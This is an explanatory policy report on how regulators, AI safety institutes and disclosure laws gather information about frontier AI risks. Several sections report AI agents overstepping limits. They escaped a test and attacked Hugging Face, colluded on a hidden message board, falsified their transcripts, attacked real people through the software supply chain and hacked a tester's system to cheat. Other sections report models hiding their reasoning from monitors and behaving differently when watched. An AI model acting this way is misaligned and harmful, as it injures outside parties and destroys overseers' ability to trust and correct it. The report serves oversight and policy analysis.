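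The argument is strongest for a company that officials have never heard of. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are known to train frontier models, and another company would struggle to join them without hiring well-known researchers and buying a great deal of computing power. With these companies, officials still face the narrower but serious problem of not knowing which systems to ask about. Legislators could remove much of the circularity by letting a regulator demand a few basic facts from any company that buys a very large amount of computing power, before anyone has decided whether the rest of the law applies.

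Even with better facts about a company, regulators can be unsure how the law applies to its internal use of AI. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Uuk, summarising the New York Times, writes that this fell into a murky area for enforcement because the EU's AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Kwon and Casper read the Act as exempting development work but covering most systems that a company puts into service for its own use. On their reading, coverage depends on whether employees are still experimenting with a model or already relying on it. That change can be gradual, and the company holds the records that would show when it happened.

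### How dependence becomes capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of the firms it oversees. In the classic account, the economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the idea to technology. A few large companies have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, while each member of the public bears little of the cost, so the companies lobby harder. Dickinson also cites Gary Marchant, the scholar of the pacing problem, who thinks regulators turn to experts in the regulated industry partly because they lack their own expertise and resources.

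This dependence can produce capture without bribery or bad faith. Officials who have learned from a company's staff what is normal, what is feasible and which risks are far-fetched will tend to judge the company by its own standards. In control-system terms, the company first supplies the detector, and its interpretation of the readings then shapes the standard.

The evidence of such dependence in frontier AI is clear. Kwon and Casper note that the EU's code of practice lets companies define their own risk tiers and criteria for accepting a risk, although a company can't decide whether the Act covers it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that industry involvement in setting standards could dilute the constraints on AI agents. Capture is harder to show, because critics would have to establish that officials with independent knowledge would have written stronger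 rules, and nobody can rerun the drafting without the companies. Weak rules could also result from caution about a technology that few people understand.

Staff moves between regulators and firms, often called the revolving door, are easier to observe. Simon Möller joined the AI Office's safety unit from Google. The UK AI Security Institute hired Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. In September 2026 the British government made Leung the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These moves could help the regulators, the companies or both.

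Studies comparing officials' decisions at other agencies with their later jobs have had mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues, who studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2015, found that enforcement was on average more aggressive when the lawyer later joined a firm that defended clients against the agency, though parts of their data showed signs of leniency. A reputation for toughness and skill may have been the best way to get such a job. The results may differ because a law firm wants someone who knows how to win cases, while a company applying for patents benefits directly from a lenient examiner. An official who hopes to work for a frontier developer could have either incentive, depending on whether the developer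 values testing skill or goodwill.

Secondments, in which people work temporarily for another organisation, raise a similar problem. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs. The teams would see internal models and hear how engineers talk about them, which is how people acquire interactional expertise. But they would also work alongside people with a strong interest in the next release, and might come to share that interest. Rotating the teams regularly and having a second team in Brussels review their findings would reduce that risk, but would require more specialists, who are already scarce.

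John Nay and Troy Paredes argue in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* that agencies should hire more technologists, including from the private sector, and have them work closely with the agencies' lawyers. Paredes was a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2008 to 2013. Both work for an AI company, Norm Ai, and so have an interest in rules that encourage AI, but their point about expertise is sound. Someone who has recently trained frontier models knows which tests developers run badly and which records they keep. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, so a regulator needs to keep hiring such people, and a long ban on later work in the industry would discourage many of them from joining.

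The conflict is easier to manage case by case. An agency can keep former employees away from decisions about their old company, require everyone to sell shares in the firms they oversee, and impose a short waiting period before an official joins one of them. These rules work better in a large agency, because in a unit of 36 people the only person who understands a particular test may have to stand aside.

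Dickinson instead concludes from the danger of capture that legislators should mostly leave AI to general law and the courts. Courts are harder for an industry to capture because judges do not specialise in it. But courts also depend on experts, whom the parties often pay, and a lawsuit usually starts after someone has been harmed. A court can force a company to disclose its records, but someone first has to know enough to sue.

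### Better measures than headcount

The ratio of regulatory staff to firms is an especially misleading measure of capacity. The Financial Conduct Authority has about one employee for every eight of the more than 40,000 firms it supervises. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so the AI Office's safety unit has more than one person per signatory. By this measure, the unit is about ten times as well staffed as the Financial Conduct Authority. Comparing its staff with the developers' employees instead would make it look far too small. Neither ratio measures how many dangers the unit can tell apart or how many it could respond to.

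Variety depends on how much people's abilities differ. Thirty-six people who all run the same test provide no more variety than one, while eight people who can each test reliably for a different danger could distinguish 2⁸, or 256, combinations of dangers. A useful first indicator is the number of kinds of risk that a regulator's own staff can test for without relying on the developer's results. The Commission's list includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Since the safety unit's technical staff come particularly from cybersecurity, hiring 30 more people with that background would nearly double the headcount but might leave the biological tests entirely to the companies.

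A regulator should also measure how long it takes to finish analyzing a report after receiving it. At the pace of model releases in the first half of 2026, a regulator that took 60 days per report would finish after a stronger model had appeared. Measuring only speed could encourage shallow reading, so the regulator should also record how often it later had to correct its analysis.

The share of developers' claims that the regulator checks for itself is probably the most informative of these indicators. Suppose a company files 100 claims about a model and five are false. If officials check ten at random, and their checks are reliable, they have a 42 percent chance of finding at least one false claim. Checking 30 raises the chance to 84 percent. The company must not know in advance which claims officials will pick, and officials should check the most dangerous ones every time. In 2026, signatories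 of an open letter to EU leaders complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Regulators could also publish how often they discover a serious problem before the company or the press reveals it. In November 2026, after months of headlines about AI safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission was still asking the two companies how many incidents there had been.

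## Government AI safety institutes

Government safety institutes test models themselves, often before release, so that governments don't have to rely on developers' accounts. How much an institute adds depends on how far its tests differ from the developer's. Suppose the developer's tests catch 80 percent of dangerous abilities and the institute's catch 60 percent. If the two sets of tests fail independently, together they miss 8 percent, compared with 20 percent for the developer's tests alone. If the institute only repeats some of the developer's tests, the combined tests still miss 20 percent.

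An institute without legal powers has few responses of its own, so its findings improve control only if they change what a developer, regulator or minister does.

### The British institute and its American counterpart

The UK AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department and had around 250 staff as of August 2025. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The latest British budget added £500 million for AI testing and security, but according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), that money must also pay for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The institute's share could therefore be small.

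In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its purpose. It became industry's main contact in government for testing commercial models, with a focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Lutnick also wanted it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. By autumn 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still within the Commerce Department.

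The US centre is much weaker than the British institute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described it in November as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This threatens the centre's independence from politicians, who might prefer to keep an awkward result private. The centre has no statute of its own, so each administration can easily redirect it. A House committee approved a bill in June to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

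### A test from agreement to result

A pre-release test starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer, usually a memorandum of understanding. The US body signed its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. British testing also relies on voluntary agreements.

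The developer and the institute then agree on what access the testers will have. With ordinary access, testers send the model prompts and read its replies, as a customer would. But a model with its safeguards on may refuse a dangerous request that it could have fulfilled, so testing its abilities requires a version with the safeguards off. The British institute has tested pre-release models this way. Testers may also need to see the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) explains that the May agreements allow the American tests to take place in classified environments. This should let officials use secret knowledge about weapons that they could not type into a public chatbot.

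The time testers have with a model limits what they can find. According to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026), an executive order of June 2026 asks American developers to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release. That is long enough to run a prepared set of automated tests, but probably not to recruit novices and study whether the model helps them in a laboratory. Short testing periods also make rare behaviour harder to find. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, testers who complete 300 runs have a 26 percent chance of seeing it. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance.

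Depending on the danger being tested for, testers may ask a model expert questions about chemistry, have it try to break into a simulated computer network, or try to get it to bypass its safeguards, which is called red-teaming. Public bodies develop some of these tests with private partners. In October 2026, for example, the company Scale AI published a set of test questions about hazardous chemistry that it had developed with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

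The testers report their findings to the developer and perhaps to ministers, and may publish some of them. Publication lets outsiders check whether the tests were any good. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell which tests the government intended to run or what it would treat as a bad result.

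If the result is bad, the developer can repair the model, add safeguards or delay the release, but the government may be unable to compel any of these steps. The June order gives it no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out, and the British institute has no such authority either. Rost uses a standard definition of accountability, which requires that somebody can observe the conduct, that a competent body can demand a justification for it, and that the same body can impose consequences. A safety institute by itself meets only the first condition.

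A safety institute can still try to persuade people with more power. In November 2026 the British institute briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks, and he asked it to publish the letter, which warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham questioned the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and promised to seek an international agreement. But he only asked the developers to be transparent and responsible, so the warning had not produced a binding duty for them.

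### What the tests have found

Britain's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years and describes them in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It measured how long its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safeguards. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says this time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system. Several hours of expert work is a real obstacle to a casual user but a small one to a determined group, especially if one person finds a method and shares it.

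The AI Security Institute has also measured how quickly open models, whose weights anyone can download, catch up with the leading closed ones. On cyber tasks, it found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This lag makes a pre-release test useful even to a government that can't stop the release. If the best closed model can attack a certain kind of hospital software today, hospitals have perhaps half a year to repair it before an open model can do the same.

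Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another's actions and written reasoning so that they can stop it before it does harm. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Researchers asked models to solve mathematics problems without written working, leave certain content out of their reasoning, and try to escape from simulated closed environments while a monitor watched only their actions. Newer models did better than older ones at all three.

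The institute had predicted this kind of decline in May, in a report drawing on 25 expert interviews. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties have since weakened faster than they anticipated. But the models were following instructions, so the tests measure ability, not how often models hide things in normal use. The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The decline also matters to regulators, because a company's incident report can only describe what its own monitors recorded.

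In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was taking a cyber test at the institute, with internet access, when it attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, against real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

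After the incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It restricted internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. It could not resume most of its testing until around 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testing dangerous models is risky, and a small institute may have no second team to continue the work while it fixes its security.

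### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a test may behave well only during the test. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the British institute's earlier work showed that models could deliberately underperform on tests when told to, but there was no evidence that they did so unprompted. The December report found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are monitored, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on test results.

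A model may also behave badly in a test because it believes no real person will be harmed. A developer could then dismiss the result as an artefact of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against this, and their experiments support the recommendation, because Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation on such weak evidence that it might well make the same mistake outside a test.

Cheating also distorts test results. The AI Security Institute once set up a cyber task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. One model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system, which set off a security alert. In a less closely monitored test, a similar trick could have produced a high score unrelated to the skill being tested.

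About ten other countries have set up similar bodies, and several use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running tests, so they don't have to build their own tools. But adding institutes helps less if they all run the same tests, because a model that can recognise one institute's test can recognise everyone's. Each country therefore also needs some tests of its own.

### Mythos and the consent of the developer

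An institute can test only the models it has access to. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, the flaw-finding model it announced in April 2026, to selected organisations, though any country's computer-security agency had good reason to study it. The British institute tested the model. Germany's federal cybersecurity office discussed with Anthropic how the model worked but had no chance to test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The EU AI Office was also in touch with Anthropic but did not answer the question of whether it had access.

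EU officials could not insist on access because the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until August. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains that it was also unclear whether the AI Act covered a model that Anthropic did not offer in the EU, even if somebody used it to attack computers there. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to its new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. When access is voluntary, a company can grant it because doing so makes the company look better than a rival.

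European Commission officials were due to travel to San Francisco at the end of May to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). By 1 June, Anthropic had decided to give ENISA early access, making it the first EU agency to join the group of organisations that had it, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The EU has about 450 million people and the most detailed AI law in the world, but it secured access by request, weeks after Britain had received it through its relationship with the company.

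Britain's position was no more secure. In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, the first time this had happened with a major model, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an American official's reason: "Because they’re American companies". At about this time, ENISA received the older Mythos 5.

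*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House reversed its request and the British institute regained access after 17 days. That is a large part of the time a leading model now stays ahead. In the first half of 2026, one model held the record for only 28 days. The episode also shows that a foreign institute needs consent from both the developer and the developer's government. A legal right of access can replace the developer's consent, but a company under a European order to hand over a model and an American order to withhold it must disobey one of them.

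### The case for testers without powers

A company takes less risk in showing an unfinished model, with its safeguards off, to an institute that can't fine it for what the tests find. Its engineers can discuss weaknesses openly and fix them before release. This cooperation may have helped increase the time red-teamers needed to find a jailbreak, although the companies had their own reasons to improve their safeguards.

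Research work also attracts specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. Specialists may accept a lower salary to study unreleased models, but are less likely to accept one to check forms. A government can also set up an institute quickly. The British institute was working almost three years before the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

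The argument from frankness is the weakest of these. Companies stop being frank when the results become intolerable to them, which is when the public most needs frankness. Compulsion can also produce more detail, as it does with nuclear operators and drug companies. A government could keep some of the trust by giving the institute a legal right of access and leaving any penalties to another body. But developers will treat the institute as an enforcer if it passes on every finding, and the enforcers won't learn about the dangers it finds if it passes on nothing. The best compromise is probably a rule that it must report only dangers above an agreed level of severity, though this would need a standard that neither Britain nor the United States has written into law.

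### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts, who must be independent of AI developers and declare their interests publicly. Because they don't join the Commission's permanent staff, the EU can draw on people who wouldn't accept its pay scales or give up a university post.

The panel helps evaluate models and can also prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" that sets out the facts and its reasons. It can do this if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if it thinks that a model belongs in the Act's stricter category for systemic risk but has been overlooked. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, which include demanding documents and evaluating the model. This connects a detector to an effector, a link that the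 British and American institutes lack.

The link is loose because the Commission may decide not to act on an alert. Panel members also start with much the same information as other outsiders, and to get more they have to ask the Commission to request it from the developer. The independence rule is necessary, but it excludes many of the people who know frontier models best. Sixty experts could also easily raise more suspicions than a unit of 36 people can investigate. Further alerts would then not help, just as extra signallers would not have helped Ashby's general.

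### AI tools for regulators

Regulators can use AI to review more material, though there is little public experience of this so far. The British institute built an automated monitor to search its test records for cheating. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and compared its results with cases they had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. They treat its counts as minimum figures. A regulator could use similar tools to compare a developer's latest filing with earlier ones, or to pick out the few test records that a specialist should read. But if the tool runs on a model from a company the regulator oversees, the company could withdraw or alter the model, and the regulator's queries might reveal what it is investigating. The tool may also miss the same problems as the model it is examining, particularly if one developer trained both. Running an open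 model on the government's own computers avoids the risk of withdrawal and keeps the queries private, but on the institute's cyber tests such models were 4 to 7 months behind the ones a regulator most needs to understand.

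## Mandatory disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers

The British institute can test an American model only while the developer and the American government allow it. A legal duty to disclose gives a regulator some information without that permission. Such duties are recent in AI. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports on general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's duties took effect in January 2026, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027.

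A disclosure duty creates an information channel from the firm to the regulator. By the general form of Ashby's law, a regulator that relies on this channel can't adapt its responses to anything the channel leaves out. How much the regulator learns depends on which events the firm must report, how soon and in how much detail, and whether anyone can check the reports.

### The duties compared

California's law is SB 53 and New York's is the RAISE Act. The EU's duties come from Article 55 of the AI Act and from the code of practice that companies can sign to demonstrate compliance.

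| Law | What the developer discloses | To whom | How soon | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York | Safety framework; report on each new model | The public | Model report by release; framework changes within 30 days | Outsiders can compare the documents with what they observe |
| California | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | None in the law |
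| New York | Critical safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None in the law |
| California, New York | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same two offices | Every three months, or on another schedule | None in the law |
| EU | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model |
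| EU code | Full report on each model | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | The same |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, define a critical safety incident in the same words. New York's reporting deadline is shorter and harder to put off. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by leaving the question undecided. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

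*Article 55* of the EU AI Act sets no deadline in days for reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. Meta has not signed the code, so these deadlines do not apply to it.

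The laws differ even more in how much a report must contain. In California and New York, a report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Follow-up reports are optional. Under the EU code, the initial report also covers the harm, the chain of events, the company's response and any action it recommends to officials. The company updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and then has 60 days to send a final report with a root cause analysis.

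Kwon and Casper noted that the two states receive risk summaries without the test data. They also found no mechanism for independent verification in either law.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models taking part in one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face and compromised part of its infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed this publicly. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. OpenAI also told the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, which gives no date.

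The public account changed as outsiders investigated. At the end of July, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) described the attacker as a single agent powered by two OpenAI models. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers. LawAI notes that some agents had also falsified their own transcripts.

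These details affect what a regulator should ask for. A stronger barrier around the test is the obvious remedy if one agent escapes. But if 700 agents cooperate and some falsify the record, the developer also needs better monitoring, and officials can't treat its logs as a complete account. These details would have been hard to fit into a short and plain description filed within days.

It is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the attack. Article 55 of the AI Act already applied, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone. But the Act's definition of a serious incident covers only death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular use and did not adapt it when they added rules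 for general-purpose models. Read literally, it does not cover the attack, because Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure and "property" appears to mean physical objects.

The Commission's guidelines and the code both add serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents that should be reported. Neither binds a court, but LawAI finds this reading persuasive because incident reports exist to tell regulators about systemic risks. LawAI also had to consider whether the Act covered the two models involved in the attack. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on the market on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement was the more natural trigger for a report, which would then have to include the internal model's part. If OpenAI had been testing only the internal model, the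 attack could have been just as dangerous, but it would have been less clear that OpenAI had to report it.

SB 53 probably did not require a report. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident depend on actual harm. The theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model count only if someone is injured or dies, and a catastrophic risk counts only if it materialises, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth kind is a model using deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The false transcripts might qualify, but a company could argue in good faith that they did not. New York's law has the same definition and was not yet in force.

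### Events that the definitions leave out

OpenAI did not report another incident to the AI Office. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the definition may be part of the reason.

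A narrow definition of a reportable incident makes a company's silence hard to interpret. Suppose one of 64 equally likely kinds of incident has occurred, which is 6 bits of uncertainty, and the law requires a report for only four of them. Even if every report identifies the incident exactly, the regulator learns only 0.46 bits on average, because it usually receives no report and the incident could be any of the other 60 kinds. If the law covered 32 kinds, the average would be 3.5 bits. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours changes neither figure, so New York will mostly learn of the same few kinds of incident sooner.

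LawAI recommends that California require companies to report certain events even if no one is harmed, including unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model circumventing its developer's controls, and a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. These events are observable, so a company would not have to judge how much catastrophic risk had increased. LawAI also wants the emergency office to be able to add categories by regulation. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like the one at Hugging Face. New York's office can already add reporting requirements by regulation, which may let it fill some of the gap without a new statute.

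Near misses are harder to define. The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A signatory may have to update its report on the model after a near miss, and data on near misses can appear in a later incident report, but the code does not require a separate report. Taken literally, the definition could cover almost every request for help with a weapon that a model refused. LawAI would limit reporting in the EU to near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk. That test would require the same kind of judgment that makes California's deception clause so uncertain. A short list of near misses that always count, such as a model reaching the internet from a closed test, would be easier to enforce. Companies could report the rest as monthly totals.

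### Too many reports, or too little in them

Broader definitions produce more reports, and a small office can study only some of them. Suppose 200 arrive in a month, five describe something serious, and the staff have time for 20. If they choose at random, they will on average study one serious report every two months.

A template lets officials sort reports by fixed entries, such as whether the model acted outside the company's computers and whether the incident is continuing, and the Commission has published one for serious incidents. If sorting put four of the five serious reports among the 20, the office would find eight times as many as it would by choosing at random. The code also lets a company combine similar incidents in one report and match the detail to the severity, which saves work for both the company and the office.

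Companies fill in the reports, however, and may describe a serious event as a minor one. Officials should therefore also study a random sample of the reports they would otherwise set aside, since random checks help here as they do with developers' claims about a model. They would need to see more than the company's description to recognise a concealed danger.

SB 53 doesn't allow the emergency office to demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation. LawAI recommends that the office be able to compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, and direct a developer to investigate specific questions. Under this proposal, developers would have to preserve evidence for five years, about as long as signatories of the EU code already keep incident records.

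### What companies choose to find out

SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, so a company that carries out fewer assessments has less to disclose. The summaries are due every three months by default, but the developer may set another reasonable schedule. In New York, the office must agree to such a change. Developers in both states may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security from their published documents, as long as they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

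Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers that make them face fines. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The ban should discourage lies, but it does little about ignorance, because an executive who never commissioned a test can truthfully say that the company has no evidence of danger.

LawAI would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. It would also replace the summaries with quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk, and require an update within 24 hours if a risk substantially exceeded the level last reported. A company that had not studied biological risk would have to admit this, leave out a required part of the report, or invent an answer, and officials could act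 on any of these. Checking the answers would still require someone with access to the company's records, such as an outside auditor.

### What makes people report

Aviation has decades of experience in persuading people to report their own mistakes. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

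The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The FAA generally does not fine or suspend a person for an unintentional violation if they reported it to NASA within ten days, though this protection excludes crimes and accidents.

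Denmark offers clearer evidence because its rules changed abruptly. In 2001 its parliament made reports of aviation incidents confidential, gave people who reported promptly protection from punishment, and made failure to report an offence. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports from controllers in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Because the rules changed together, the figures don't show how much each one contributed.

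LawAI suggests a similar safe harbour for AI developers, or a milder version in which the AI Office treats companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers incidents, already recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a company, unlike a pilot who misread a chart, may have deliberately accepted a danger because a safer test would have delayed a product. Protection should therefore cover prompt reports of unintended events without excusing any recklessness they reveal, and failure to report should be penalised, as in Denmark.

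AI developers also lack a reliable way to learn from one another's incidents. SB 53 lets the emergency office pass incident reports to other parts of government but not to other developers exposed to the same failure. If one company found that its agents could escape from a widely used test environment, the office could not send that company's report to others using the same environment. LawAI recommends confidential alerts to warn other developers.

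### Employees as a separate channel

Employees can tell officials what a company would rather leave out of its disclosures. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to directors every quarter. If an employee proves that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

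This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff keep California's general protection for reporting violations of law, but that helps less if the danger breaks no law, and the definitions let developers lawfully conceal many dangers. Suppose only protected employees would consider reporting a hidden danger, and each one who knows about it has a 5 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 14 percent if three such employees know and 64 percent if 20 do.

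New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protection from the final RAISE Act, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. The EU code lists a non-retaliation policy only as one example of a healthy risk culture, though the EU's general whistleblower law also applies. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to open a dedicated whistleblower channel. By August 2026 the Office had one, along with a complaint form for the public and another for companies that build products on other firms' models.

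### Disclosure on demand

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent providers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office called these "simple" requests but that they were less simple than the name suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

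When officials request information, they choose what to ask, so a narrow definition of an incident matters less. After reading about the RubyGems attack in the news, an official could ask OpenAI for every case in which its agents had accessed outside computers without permission. Signatories of the code also have to keep some material ready for such requests, including detailed test results and a record of the key decisions in their risk assessments. That record could show, for example, that a developer rejected a harder test.

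Officials still have to suspect something before they can ask about it, and the company writes the answer. The company can face a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, but officials need other evidence to recognize one. Information requests therefore work best alongside incident reports and whistleblowers, which can show officials what to ask about.

### Reports that nobody can interpret

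A regulator gains little from an accurate report that its staff don't understand. Under the EU code, for example, developers should tell the AI Office if a model's written reasoning becomes harder for people to read. A specialist would see that a common method of monitoring the model may have weakened, but a non-specialist might think the change was minor and technical.

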